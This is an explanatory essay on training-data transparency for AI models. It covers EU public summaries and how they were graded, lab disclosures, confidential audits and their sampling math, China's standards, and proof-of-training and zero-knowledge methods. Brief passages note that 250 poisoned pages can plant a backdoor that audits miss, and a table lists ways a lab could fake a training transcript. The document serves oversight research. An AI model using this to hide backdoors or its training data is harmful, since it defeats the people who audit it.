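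xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and called the ruling "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. Several groups filed briefs supporting California on 22 July. One of them, described in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), argues that laws of this kind can break up the companies' control over information about their own systems. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) expects the appeals court to rule later in 2026. Developers have to comply in the meantime.

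### Grading the first summaries

The March 2026 article by Blankvoort and colleagues drew on their peer-reviewed paper, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026), which tried to measure the quality of the EU summaries. They reviewed earlier research on judging documentation and chose six criteria. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up a transparency score. Accessibility and comprehension make up a usefulness score, which reflects whether a reader could act on the information.

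They broke the template into 242 small checks, such as whether the provider gave its name and, separately, its contact details. An evaluator scored each check 0, 0.5 or 1 and weighted the score by importance. They then averaged the scores by criterion and section and converted them to a grade from A+ to F. A second evaluator reviewed the first one's scores and recorded no disagreements, which is weaker evidence of reliability than agreement between two people scoring separately.

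By January 2026 they had found four summaries, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 11B Instruct | SpeakLeash, a Polish open project | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
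| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

Bielik lost points for sending readers to separate papers for its public data sources, and SmolLM3 for leaving out a field on synthetic data. Bria trained only on licensed data, which the template barely covers, so its high score partly reflects how few questions applied. In its document, Microsoft answered a question about public data by saying that it follows all laws on personal information. But Microsoft had not labelled the document as an AI Act summary, and none was due yet because Phi-4 came out before August 2025.

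The researchers searched first for summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI, and found none.

A provider could lose points without breaking the law, because Blankvoort and colleagues counted optional fields as mandatory to reward developers who volunteered more information. They also graded the documents without access to the training data, so even the "correctness" score can't show that a summary is true.

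### What the leading labs have published

All six companies now publish summaries, though several did so shortly before they could be fined. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) is dated 2 July, more than seven months after the Gemini 3 Pro model it covers went on sale in the EU. AI Accountability Lab's *Muse Spark* (2026) dates the latest version of Meta's summary to 8 July. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) followed on 29 July, four days before enforcement began.

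Developers have continued to publish summaries since then. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated 2 September, the day before the model's release. The second version of SpacexAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), dated 12 August, extends xAI's earlier document to cover Grok 4.6. Anthropic has added summaries for Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, among others.

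On synthetic data, OpenAI gives the most specific answer of the three quoted here. It names its own models, "including GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4", and says it also used "specialized internal and third-party models", which it doesn't name. The rules may allow this if the third-party models are not general-purpose, since a provider must name only general-purpose models on the market. A rival still couldn't tell from this whether its own model was one of the third-party models.

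Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists types of model where the template asks for names: "speech to text models, large language models (LLM), and vision-language models (VLM)". It adds that unreleased Anthropic models generated some of the data. Google says it relied on "the externally available Gemini 3 family of models" and "may use" fine-tuned internal models and other models that are not general-purpose. Maynard reports in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* that xAI ticked all six source categories, including synthetic data.

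The labs have also avoided the template's most concrete requirement, the list of domains. OpenAI mentions types of site, such as patent repositories and "region-specific portals". Anthropic says that its data include "Top-level domains such as .com, .org, and .net", although the template's model answer is "example.com". *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from the AI Accountability Lab, the Dublin research group to which Blankvoort and Pandit belong, found that no provider had said which websites it crawls. Most named Common Crawl without saying which of its dated snapshots they used, so site owners couldn't look up what the data contained. Mistral did not name its crawler, which makes the crawler harder for sites to block.

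OpenAI's answers on user data are hard to interpret. It ticked "no" for data from interactions with the model and "yes" for data from its other services, then listed ChatGPT and Codex, which people use to interact with its models. Perhaps it took "the model" to mean GPT-6 Astra, which nobody outside the company could have used before its release.

*GPAI Training Transparency*, the AI Accountability Lab's running list of results, includes 80 summaries, 64 of them graded. The graded summaries from these six companies scored C or C+ for transparency and C or D+ for usefulness, while several small open developers got A or A+. The group also lists 46 models that it believes need a summary and lack one, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra. Some of the 46 may be variants that another model's summary covers. OpenAI's summary for Astra names "GPT-5.6" as a source of synthetic data but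 does not specify the variant or link to a summary, so even the immediate source of that data is unclear.

### Who could use a complete summary

These documents may improve under pressure from the AI Office. A better test of the position is to ask what different readers could learn if a provider filled in every field honestly and as the Commission intended.

| Reader | Question | What a complete summary would provide |
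|---|---|---|
| Rights holder | Did the provider crawl my website? | An answer if the site is in the top 10% of domains; otherwise only if the provider agrees to tell |
| Rights holder | Was my work in a public dataset? | The names of large datasets, which the rights holder must then search |
| Rights holder | Did the model train on this particular book? | No answer |
| Rights holder | Did the provider respect my opt-out? | A general description of its policy |
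| Rival provider | Did the developer generate training data with my model? | Yes or no, if the rival's model is general-purpose and on the market |
| Rival provider | Which accounts collected the outputs, when, and how many? | No answer |
| Rival provider | Did my outputs arrive in a dataset somebody else had made? | Possibly the dataset's name, but not the model's |
| Safety auditor | Which models wrote the synthetic data? | Names of those on the market; some information about the others |
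| Safety auditor | What instructions did those models have? | No answer |
| Safety auditor | Which models trained on a page now known to be poisoned? | No answer, beyond the name of the dataset or domain |

Rights holders benefit most from a published summary, since the duty to publish was written largely with them in mind. The publisher of a large news site could learn whether a developer had crawled the site, which might be enough to open negotiations or start a lawsuit. A photographer's small site probably wouldn't be listed, so the summary is less useful to the people who need it most.

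If a developer had to use the summary's synthetic data field to name any competitor whose model outputs it trained on, that competitor would know to search its own logs. But a developer that had broken the competitor's terms would be admitting it in public, so it would have a strong reason to leave the name out or buy the data from an intermediary.

The summary would be of little use to a safety auditor, since it would not reveal a teacher model's hidden instructions or a few hundred poisoned pages. An auditor could use the names of the teacher models to decide where to look first, but would need much more detailed files to find anything.

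### False statements and vague ones

Critics object that nobody outside the company can check a summary. If a developer lists 40,000 domains and leaves out one whose owner might sue, outsiders can't tell that the list is incomplete. Under the EU AI Act, the AI Office can check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, but it will not review individual works or check whether specific content was used.

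Supporters reply that a false public statement creates liability. Providers must report accurately and in good faith, and the AI Office can order corrections and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Other people can also test a published summary later, since an employee may know that it is false or a court in a copyright case may order the company to hand over its files. AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own, so a case in California would probably have to rest on the state's general law against unfair business practices.

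This reply is convincing for specific statements. A developer that writes "we did not use any other company's model" takes a serious risk if hundreds of employees know otherwise. The reply is much less convincing for phrases such as "may use" or "a broad range of publicly available online material", which are almost impossible to prove false. A company worried about liability therefore has a reason to write vaguely, and the summaries published so far suggest that labs are doing so.

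Regulators can treat a vague summary as a breach in itself. Anyone can see when a summary lacks a domain list, and the AI Office could demand one without seeing any training data. According to the AI Accountability Lab, citing Euractiv, the Office is now investigating whether providers' summaries comply.

Fines and stricter wording wouldn't help with errors that the developer doesn't know about. The vendor in the example named itself as the owner of conversations it had no right to sell. A lab that trusted the vendor could describe the purchase in good faith and still mislead readers of its summary.

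## Keeping detailed records for auditors and regulators

An auditor with access to the lab's files would have had a fair chance of catching the vendor's false claim. The lab's approval record shows that the vendor never supplied the terms for Orrin-4. An auditor who noticed this could have asked the vendor for its contracts with the people who wrote the other answers. Supporters of confidential audits want developers to keep records this detailed and show them to somebody who can demand further documents.

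### The case for showing records in confidence

The usual model for this is financial auditing. A listed company publishes accounts that summarize millions of transactions in a few pages. Its auditor sees the invoices, contracts and bank statements behind them and publishes an opinion, but the documents stay private. An auditor of training data could likewise read vendor contracts, mixture weights and the links between individual rows, and tell the public only whether the records support what the developer has said.

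Public summaries stay short to protect trade secrets, but an auditor can inspect those secrets under a confidentiality agreement. Some records, such as a list of the users whose conversations went into a model, could never be published anyway.

An auditor can also follow up on vague statements that readers of a public summary have no way to check. If the summary says a lab "may use" other companies' models, the auditor can ask which models and which accounts, and look at the bills. The detail that matters for safety may be something like a teacher model's hidden instruction, which a lab is unlikely to publish.

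Detailed records alone are not enough for accountability. Ojewale and colleagues point out that it also requires identifiable people who have to answer questions and face possible consequences. Accountability therefore depends largely on what the law lets an auditor or regulator demand.

### What EU providers must document

Annex XI of the AI Act lists the technical documentation that providers of general-purpose models must keep. The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), which companies can sign to help show that they comply, turns the list into a form. Providers of free and open-source models are mostly exempt, unless the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk.

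These are the entries on data in the *Model Documentation Form*:

| Entry | What the provider writes | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Ticks against six kinds of source, the same six as in the public summary | AI Office, national authorities, companies building on the model |
| How it obtained and selected the data | About 300 words, including how it labelled data, which models generated synthetic data, and how it got the rights to data from third parties | AI Office, national authorities |
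| Number of data points | Totals for training, testing and validation | AI Office (two significant figures), national authorities (one) |
| Scope and main characteristics | About 200 words | AI Office, national authorities |
| Curation | About 300 words on cleaning and other processing | AI Office, national authorities, companies building on the model |
| Unsuitable sources | About 400 words on how it looks for illegal content, unlawfully processed personal data and the like | AI Office, national authorities |
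| Bias | About 200 words | AI Office, national authorities |

The recommended lengths add up to 1,400 words for all the data behind a model. The lab in the example would tick the box for private datasets from third parties and perhaps write a sentence about the vendor's licence. As in the public summary, Orrin-4 might not appear, because the lab bought the answers ready-made. The form has no entries for individual datasets, accounts or prompts. It improves on the public summary by including a question about how the provider got the rights to purchased data, though the lab could answer honestly and still be wrong about the vendor.

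Signatories must keep old versions of the documentation until ten years after the model goes on the market and protect the documentation from "unintended alterations". That wording covers accidental changes by a careless employee, but not a lab deliberately rewriting an awkward entry. Hash chains and copies of the hashes held outside the lab address that case.

The AI Office sees none of this until it asks, and under the form it may ask only for items that are strictly necessary for its work. However, *Article 91*, on the European Commission's website, lets the Commission go beyond the form and demand "any additional information that is necessary" to assess whether a provider complies. That could include a full inventory of datasets, with the contracts, if the Commission needed it to check the provider's copyright policy. The Commission can fine a provider for an incomplete or false answer,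 and the provider remains responsible for omissions even if its lawyers reply for it.

If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to evaluate it, according to the European Commission's *Article 92* page. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists what evaluators may get access to: programming interfaces, source code, weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and up to all the access that the provider's employees have. It doesn't mention training data. The Commission could argue that employees' access includes the data stores, and a provider could reply that the power covers access to a model and that a dataset isn't a model. Nobody has yet tested this in court.

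### The Commission's first requests

In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission describes talks with companies as its "first tool of choice". But an official said in March that larger providers had been hesitant to share information, including through the public summary (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*).

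The Commission first used its formal powers in late August 2026. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes two sets of requests. The first went to developers of the most advanced models and covered how they prevent model theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. The second, about copyright, went to developers that had not published a training summary or had not answered informal questions. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* adds that these companies must now supply detailed summaries.

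Reports differ on how many companies received the Commission's requests. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reports that the Commission confirmed requests to more than 30 companies in all, while Euractiv gives that figure for the copyright requests alone. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, later spoke of about 10 companies for safety and about 20 for copyright and training data. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026).

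These accounts describe demands for explanations and overdue summaries. None mentions a demand for dataset inventories or purchase contracts, so the Commission seems so far to have used its power mainly to obtain a public document, although that power could also support an audit. The Commission's powers are also weaker for models than for some AI systems. Mondaq describes a right to interview people and inspect premises only for certain AI systems that the AI Office supervises, such as those a company builds on its own model. For the models themselves, it describes only evaluations and requests for information.

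### China's standards for training data

China's rules come closer to requiring a record of each source. The current standard for training data is GB/T 45652-2025, *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能预训练和优化训练数据安全规范* (2025), from the State Administration for Market Regulation. The title translates roughly as "Cybersecurity technology: security specifications for generative AI pretraining and fine-tuning data". The standard sets security requirements for the data and describes how to assess them. Providers can use it to assess themselves, and third parties can use it to assess providers.

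TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, adopted a data security standard for generative AI pre-training on 25 April 2025. The standard requires developers to attach metadata such as the source, web addresses, and the names of datasets and organisations, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Data Security Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-training Standards*. Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 Data Security Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-training Standard* gives its effective date as 1 November 2025.

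The "T" in GB/T marks a recommended standard, which companies don't strictly have to follow. But they have a practical reason to follow it, because a companion standard on AI services supports the official process for registering and testing those services. The companion mainly targets services with "public opinion–shaping attributes or social mobilization capabilities", as translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. According to the translation, assessors can use the two standards together.

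A technical document that TC260 published in 2024, the forerunner of the companion standard, illustrates the checks involved. A developer needed a licence for open-source data, collection records for data it had gathered itself, a valid contract for purchased data, and records of consent for users' inputs. If a seller could not support its claims about where the data came from, the developer was not supposed to use the data. The lab in the example would have failed this test when its lawyer accepted a warranty in place of the missing terms.

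The 2024 document also set out a check in which assessors read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items from the training data, looking for banned content, which in China includes political speech. At least 96% of the items had to pass. Whether an item passed did not depend on records of its origin.

### Audit schemes that may not reach the data

A law about AI audits need not require anyone to examine training data. The version of California's AB 1405 that legislators considered in 2025 would require AI auditors to enrol in a public register and follow rules of conduct, but what they examine would depend on the separate law or contract that called for the audit.

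The White House Accord that six companies signed on 29 September 2026 is voluntary. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). An audit of internal controls tests whether a company follows its own procedures. It would cover training data only if the company had procedures for recording the data and the auditor was instructed to check those procedures.

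### An audit step by step

Suppose a regulator appoints an auditor to check run R1, in which the invented lab fine-tuned its model on 620,000 examples, 31,000 of them from D3. She might proceed as follows.

1. **Obtain the inventory.** The lab gives her a list of every dataset in the run, with its version, number of rows and hash. She keeps a copy of the list and the hashes before she tells anyone what she will examine, so the lab can't quietly improve its records afterwards.

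2. **Match the inventory to other records.** She compares the list with records that other people made for other purposes, such as payments to data vendors, bills for the use of other companies' models, crawler logs, and listings of the lab's stored files. She works in both directions. Each dataset should have files and some evidence of how the lab got it, and each payment or large folder should correspond to a dataset on the list or have another explanation. She also checks that the rows add up to the number of examples the training program counted.

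3. **Draw a sample.** She picks rows at random from the inventory. She does this herself, since a lab that chose the rows could choose well-documented ones.

4. **Trace each row backwards and forwards.** For a row in D3, she finds its parent in D2 and the original conversation in D1, then the contract with the vendor. She writes to the vendor directly for evidence that it owned the conversation. Going forwards, she checks that the file the training program read has the same hash as D3, and that the row entered the run after step 4,000, as the record states.

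5. **Interview staff.** She talks separately to the engineer who ran the filter, the data lead who approved the purchase and the lawyer who signed the waiver. Useful questions include which datasets the team considered and dropped, and whether anyone ever brings in data outside the normal process.

This audit would go badly for the lab. In a sample of 300 rows from D3, about 74 would descend from Orrin-4's answers, and none of those would have terms attached. The lawyer's waiver would not help, because it had expired before the run began. The auditor might also discover that the vendor had no right to sell the contractors' answers, but that would depend on the vendor's reply, and a vendor willing to forge contracts might well fool her.

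### How large a sample

Let $f$ be the share of items in the inventory that lack proper documents. A single random draw misses them with probability $1-f$. If the inventory is much larger than the sample, the chance that $n$ draws miss all of them is

$$P(\text{miss}) = (1-f)^n$$

For $f = 0.01$ and $n = 300$, this gives $0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$. A sample of 300 therefore catches a 1% problem about 95% of the time. Solving for $n$ gives the number of draws needed for 95% confidence, $n = \ln 0.05 / \ln(1-f)$, which is close to $3/f$ when $f$ is small.

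| Undocumented share | Draws for a 95% chance of finding at least one | Working time at 20 minutes an item |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 20 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 100 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,000 hours |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 10,000 hours |

(The 20 minutes is a guess, and tracing a purchased conversation back to its author could take days.)

A sample of 300 documents works about as well for a dataset of a billion documents as for one of a million, which is the best argument that auditors could cope with the largest models. But the formula applies to whatever pool the auditor draws from. Common Crawl supplied 97% of the documents available for Olmo 3's pretraining corpus, so a sample of 300 from the whole pool would contain about 291 crawled web pages and nine documents from everything else. A small fine-tuning set would probably not appear in it at all. The auditor should draw a separate sample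 from each source or stage of training, and spend more effort on purchased data and model outputs, where contracts matter most.

A clean sample can also leave many missing documents undetected. If all 300 rows sampled from D3 have their documents, the auditor can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of D3's rows lack them, but 1% of D3 is 310 rows.

This kind of sampling also would not catch the poisoning attack that Souly and colleagues tested, because a poisoned page can have a complete and accurate provenance record. The auditor would need about 12 million draws from a billion documents to have a 95% chance of drawing even one of 250 poisoned pages, and she would then have to recognise it.

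### Data missing from the inventory

These figures apply only to items on the list. Suppose the lab removes D3 from the inventory and gives the auditor a list of the other 589,000 examples, all well documented. The share of undocumented items in that list is zero, so the chance of missing D3 is $(1-0)^n = 1$ for any number of draws $n$. The auditor could check all 589,000 rows and correctly report that each had its documents.

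Only the matching and the interviews could reveal the gap. The training program counted 620,000 examples, but the inventory adds up to 589,000, and the lab's bank records show a payment to the vendor in March. Financial auditors also check for false entries and missing entries in different ways. They trace entries in the accounts back to invoices to check that the sales happened. To look for unrecorded sales, they start with other documents, such as delivery notes, and check that each sale appears in the accounts.

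This is only as reliable as the other records. A lab that wanted to hide D3 could alter the count, since it runs the training program. Bank records are much harder to alter, but they won't show a pirated collection of books, because the engineer who downloads it pays nobody. The file might sit in a storage account that the auditor doesn't know about, and the lab could delete it after the run. Some researchers try to detect omitted data by testing the finished model, which requires no inventory. An auditor who has only the lab's own files can discover the omission only if whoever removed the dataset missed a trace or an employee mentions it.

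### Objections to relying on auditors

Critics of AI audits worry that auditors will go easy on the companies that pay them. Arthur Andersen's audit of Enron is an example from finance. In 2000, the firm earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and about $27 million for other work for the company, and it approved accounts that hid much of Enron's debt. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which bars auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit and created a board to inspect audit firms.

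For model evaluations in the EU, the Commission chooses the expert. Under the implementing regulation, it must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with any provider, and look at contracts between them over at least the previous 12 months. The expert must declare any interests, and the Commission can end the appointment if serious doubts arise. The Commission only has to take these ties "into account", though, so an expert with a recent contract isn't automatically excluded. These rules would not apply to an auditor that the lab hired itself.

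Qualified auditors may also be hard to find. Virkkunen told journalists that assessing advanced models is getting harder and requires a great deal of expertise and enough time, but she was talking about evaluating models, and much of a provenance audit is easier. An ordinary accountant can match payments to datasets and ask a vendor for its contracts. Experts are needed for the later steps, where a model rewrites the data or writes its own answers during reinforcement learning, because there is no outside document to trace that text to. A team of accountants and experts could cover both. But many of the people who understand how the largest labs handle data work for those labs or used to, which makes the independence rules harder to satisfy.

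The hardest objection to answer seems to be that audits turn into box-ticking. A provider can complete the data entries in the EU's documentation form in about 1,400 words, and an auditor could confirm that they were all filled in without ever opening a dataset. New York City's audit law has had discouraging results. Since 2023, it has required employers to publish bias audits of some automated hiring tools. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) looked at 391 employers and found audit reports from 18. It couldn't determine how many of the others were breaking the law, because the law left employers to judge whether their tools were covered.

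Supporters can reply that the steps of an audit matter more than the form. An auditor who picks her own sample and writes to the vendor herself tests whether the paperwork is true. Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in 2020 after it admitted that €1.9 billion in its accounts probably didn't exist. The Financial Times reported that its auditor, EY, had for years relied on documents from the company and a trustee without asking the bank that supposedly held much of the money.

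To check the source of the lab's 12,000 synthetic answers, the auditor could ask the company behind Orrin-4 whether the vendor's account appears in its serving log, much as a financial auditor checks a company's records with its bank. But she has promised to keep the lab's purchases secret, so she can only ask if the lab agrees.

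## Making records provable without trusting the lab

The lab had written nearly everything the auditor of run R1 read, apart from the bank records and the vendor's reply, so she could still sign off on a false record. A hash chain won't prevent this, because a lab can chain false entries as easily as true ones. Supporters of provable records want to tie the record to the model's weights, using evidence that even the people who ran the training would find hard to forge.

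### The case for proof

Anyone who wants to know what a model was trained on now has to rely on the developer's reputation. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, argue that this gets riskier as more companies build large models, and that countries with military AI programmes may not believe each other at all. They add that knowing the training data helps auditors test a model more effectively. For example, if the data included texts on writing cyber exploits, an auditor would know to test for that skill.

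Proof would also ease some of the problems with auditors. Checking a proof means following fixed rules, so it matters less who pays the checker. Some kinds of proof reveal nothing about the data, so a lab could show them even to a competitor.

The methods below all start with a commitment to the dataset, usually the root of a Merkle tree. An auditor can then check that the finished weights were trained on that dataset by repeating parts of the training, verifying a mathematical proof, or relying on a signature from the chip that ran the training.

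### Repeating parts of the training

Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning in 2021 to let developers show that they had trained a model and not stolen it. A thief has the final weights but not the earlier checkpoints. The developer gives a verifier a training transcript, which contains the checkpoints, the data used between them and the settings. The verifier loads one checkpoint, trains on the listed data, and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

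*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposes licensing training data through a public trust and using these transcripts to check that a developer trained only on the trust's data. Without this check, the developer could train on a private scrape first and switch to the trust's data later.

Proof-of-learning only has to defeat cheats who spend less computing power than the original training took. A lab hiding a dataset might be willing to spend more, so Choi and colleagues set a stricter goal, which they call proof-of-training-data. A false transcript should fail however much computing power the lab can realistically afford. Their protocol has six steps:

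1. Before training, the lab hashes every document, adds a short random number of its choice, and hashes the result to get a seed: $s = H(H(d_1), H(d_2), \ldots, H(d_a), s_{\text{rand}})$.
2. A public random-number generator turns the seed into the model's starting weights and the order of the documents.
3. The lab trains the model and saves checkpoints at regular intervals, as labs do anyway.
4. It gives the verifier the data, code, settings and checkpoints.
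5. The verifier recomputes the seed and checks the starting weights and the order.
6. The verifier tests every segment between checkpoints for signs that the lab used the listed data, and retrains a few suspicious ones.

The seed makes it hard to invent an innocent training history for a finished model. Without it, a lab could claim starting weights that were already close to the final ones, or construct examples that each push the weights toward them. Because the seed depends on the dataset, changing one comma changes both the starting weights and the order of the examples. The lab would need to find a different dataset that leads to the weights it already has, from starting weights and in an order it can't choose. Choi and colleagues argue that this is infeasible, but have not proved it.

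The tests in step 6 rely on memorisation. The loss measures how badly a model predicts a text, and it tends to fall for texts the model has just trained on. For a text $d$ and a checkpoint $W$, the score is

$$M(d, W) = \text{average loss on held-out texts} - \text{loss on } d$$

Choi and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters on about 8.8 billion tokens and saved 18 checkpoints. On average, a segment's texts scored highest at the checkpoint immediately after it, and their scores then faded. A made-up checkpoint doesn't show this pattern. The pattern also appeared in Pythia, a public family of models whose developers published the exact order of the training data, and it was clearer in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the 70-million-parameter one.

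A related test estimates how much of the claimed data the lab skipped. The verifier measures how much each text's score rose during the segment and finds the threshold below which 10% of the held-out texts fall. Suppose 1% of the claimed texts would fall below it if the lab had trained on all of them. If the lab skipped half, the skipped half would behave like held-out texts, so the share of claimed texts below the threshold would be $0.5 \times 1\% + 0.5 \times 10\% = 5.5\%$. Dividing this by 10% gives an upper limit of 55% on the share skipped.

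Testing 1% of the texts in each segment takes about 1.3% of the computing power used for training, not counting any retraining of segments.

| What the lab does | How the verifier can respond |
|---|---|
| Claims starting weights that it chose to be close to the final ones | Recompute them from the seed |
| Invents or reorders examples so that they seem to lead to the final weights | Recompute the order from the seed |
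| Joins the start of one run to the end of another, to hide what the second run trained on before the join | Look for a jump in the weights and for earlier texts that the later checkpoints haven't memorised |
| Disguises the jump with averages of two checkpoints | Test the invented checkpoints for memorisation |
| Trains on a substantial amount of undeclared data | Look for unusually large changes in the weights, then retrain those segments |
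| Skips data that it claims to have used | Estimate the share skipped, then retrain |
| Adds a modest amount of undeclared data in a few segments | No reliable response |
| Makes small direct edits to the weights | No response |
| Temporarily lowers the learning rate to disguise a large change | Unclear |

If the lab tried to hide D3 by leaving it out of its transcript of run R1, retraining would probably expose it. D3's 31,000 rows all entered after step 4,000, where they made up about 10% of the examples. In the GPT-2 experiments, retraining exposed a mere 5% addition of GitHub code to a single segment, although those experiments were on pretraining. R1 is also short enough for an auditor to repeat in full.

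Nobody could routinely audit pretraining by repeating it. Choi and colleagues note that a government that repeated every run would need as much computing power as all the developers combined. If one of GPT-2's 18 training segments were bad, an auditor who retrained three at random would have a one in six chance of picking it, so she has to use the tests that need less computing power to choose which segments to retrain. These tests miss small additions to the training data, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet detect copyright violations or inserted backdoors. It would almost certainly miss the 250 poisoned documents that were enough to create a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

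The protocol also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, which matters more now than it did in 2023. The seed depends on data that exist before training starts, but in reinforcement learning the model writes its answers during the run. A lab could record the answers as it went along, but the seed would no longer stop the lab from inventing a false history.

### Why honest reruns differ

A verifier who correctly repeats a segment usually won't get exactly the same weights. Computers round numbers after each operation, so the order of additions can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 + 4 comes to 1,000 if the computer adds from left to right, because 1,004 rounds down each time. If it adds the fours first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Graphics processors (GPUs) split long sums into many parts, and the order in which they add the parts can vary from run to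 run and between types of chip. These rounding differences accumulate over thousands of training steps.

The verifier therefore has to allow some error. If the lab's transcript goes from checkpoint $W_{i-1}$ to $W_i$ and the rerun ends at $\hat W_i$, the error is

$$\frac{\lVert \hat W_i - W_i \rVert}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert \hat W_i - W_{i-1} \rVert + \lVert W_i - W_{i-1} \rVert\right)}$$

The error is the distance between the two endpoints divided by the average distance travelled. If both runs move the weights by 10 units and end 0.5 apart, the error is 5%. A strict limit on this error would lead to false accusations against honest labs, while a generous one would leave room to hide data. Shorter segments reduce the differences between runs but require more checkpoints. For a model with a trillion parameters, the weights alone take up 2 terabytes per checkpoint at 16 bits each, and resuming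 training requires other stored values too.

In 2024, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh proposed a way to remove these differences. The lab trains at a higher precision than it needs, rounds the results at agreed points, and records how it rounded borderline values so that the verifier can round them the same way. The researchers reproduced training exactly on three types of Nvidia GPU, but their largest model had only 117 million parameters. Liang, Guo and colleagues object in *zkLLMPoT* (2026) that such schemes still need a third party who can rerun the training. Choi and colleagues suggest that the lab could do the rerun on its own machines and save checkpoints more often, so the verifier would have much shorter stretches to repeat.

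### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a lab convince an auditor that a computation gave a certain result, without revealing the inputs or requiring the auditor to repeat the computation.

Most of the work in training a language model is multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. Suppose a lab claims that $AB = C$, where each matrix has 4,096 rows and columns. Computing the product the usual way takes about 69 billion multiplications. An auditor can instead pick a random column of numbers $r$ and check whether $A(Br) = Cr$, which takes about 50 million. If any entry of $C$ is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ.

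In this simple check, the auditor sees all three matrices. Training proofs generally use a related method called sumcheck, in which the lab commits to the matrices and the auditor tests the claim at a single random point. Extra cryptography hides the values from the auditor. For operations other than adding and multiplying, such as exponentials, the lab shows that each result appears in a public table of correct answers.

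Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, apply these tools to LoRA fine-tuning, which trains only a small add-on. Their system works like this:

1. The lab commits to the dataset, the starting model and a manifest, which lists the permitted sources and licences and the training settings. Each example's hash also covers its source, licence and preprocessing.
2. The lab picks the examples for each step. It can use a public seed, which lets the auditor reproduce the choice, or keep the choice secret and prove only that the examples came from the dataset.
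3. For every step, it proves that it computed the loss, the gradients and the new weights correctly.
4. It combines the proofs for all the steps into a single proof.
5. The auditor checks that proof against the commitments.

The result ties the fine-tuned model to its starting model, dataset and settings. It can also show that the lab kept to a quota, such as a maximum share of medical examples. For examples of 2,048 tokens, proving each step took 16.8 seconds with a rank-8 add-on and 31.2 seconds with a rank-16 one. The final proof was 4.1 or 5.7 megabytes, depending on the proof system, and took less than 0.2 seconds to check. The method requires rounded arithmetic, which raised perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, by 2% to 3%.

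Akgül and colleagues conclude that verifiable fine-tuning is feasible today, but their figures are hard to interpret. They don't name the model they fine-tuned or give its number of parameters, which strongly affects the proving time. One pass through their largest dataset, which has 200,000 examples, should take about 3,100 steps at the stated batch size of 64, yet they report results for passes of 10,000 steps.

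The largest model for which anyone appears to have proved actual training steps has 13 billion parameters. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *zkLoRA*, proved LoRA steps on six models, including the forward pass, the gradients and the update. On a single GPU, a step on one example took 122 to 249 seconds to prove, plus 156 to 554 seconds to compute the commitments, for a total of up to about 13 minutes. The auditor could check the proof in under 4 seconds. Akgül and colleagues took only 17 seconds for a step with 64 examples, so their model was probably very small.

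At 13 minutes per example, proving all 620,000 examples in run R1 would take about 16 years on one GPU. But the lab can prove separate steps at the same time, so 1,000 GPUs could finish in about six days if the proofs parallelised well. A large company could afford that for an important fine-tuning run.

Pretraining is harder to prove because it changes every weight. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes Kaizen, a 2024 system that proves all the calculations in a training step and combines the proofs from successive steps. According to Liang and colleagues' comparison, each step takes 882 seconds to prove, plus 218 seconds for the commitment, for an image model with only 10.1 million parameters. They call it impractical with current techniques to prove every backward pass, which computes the gradients, for a large language model.

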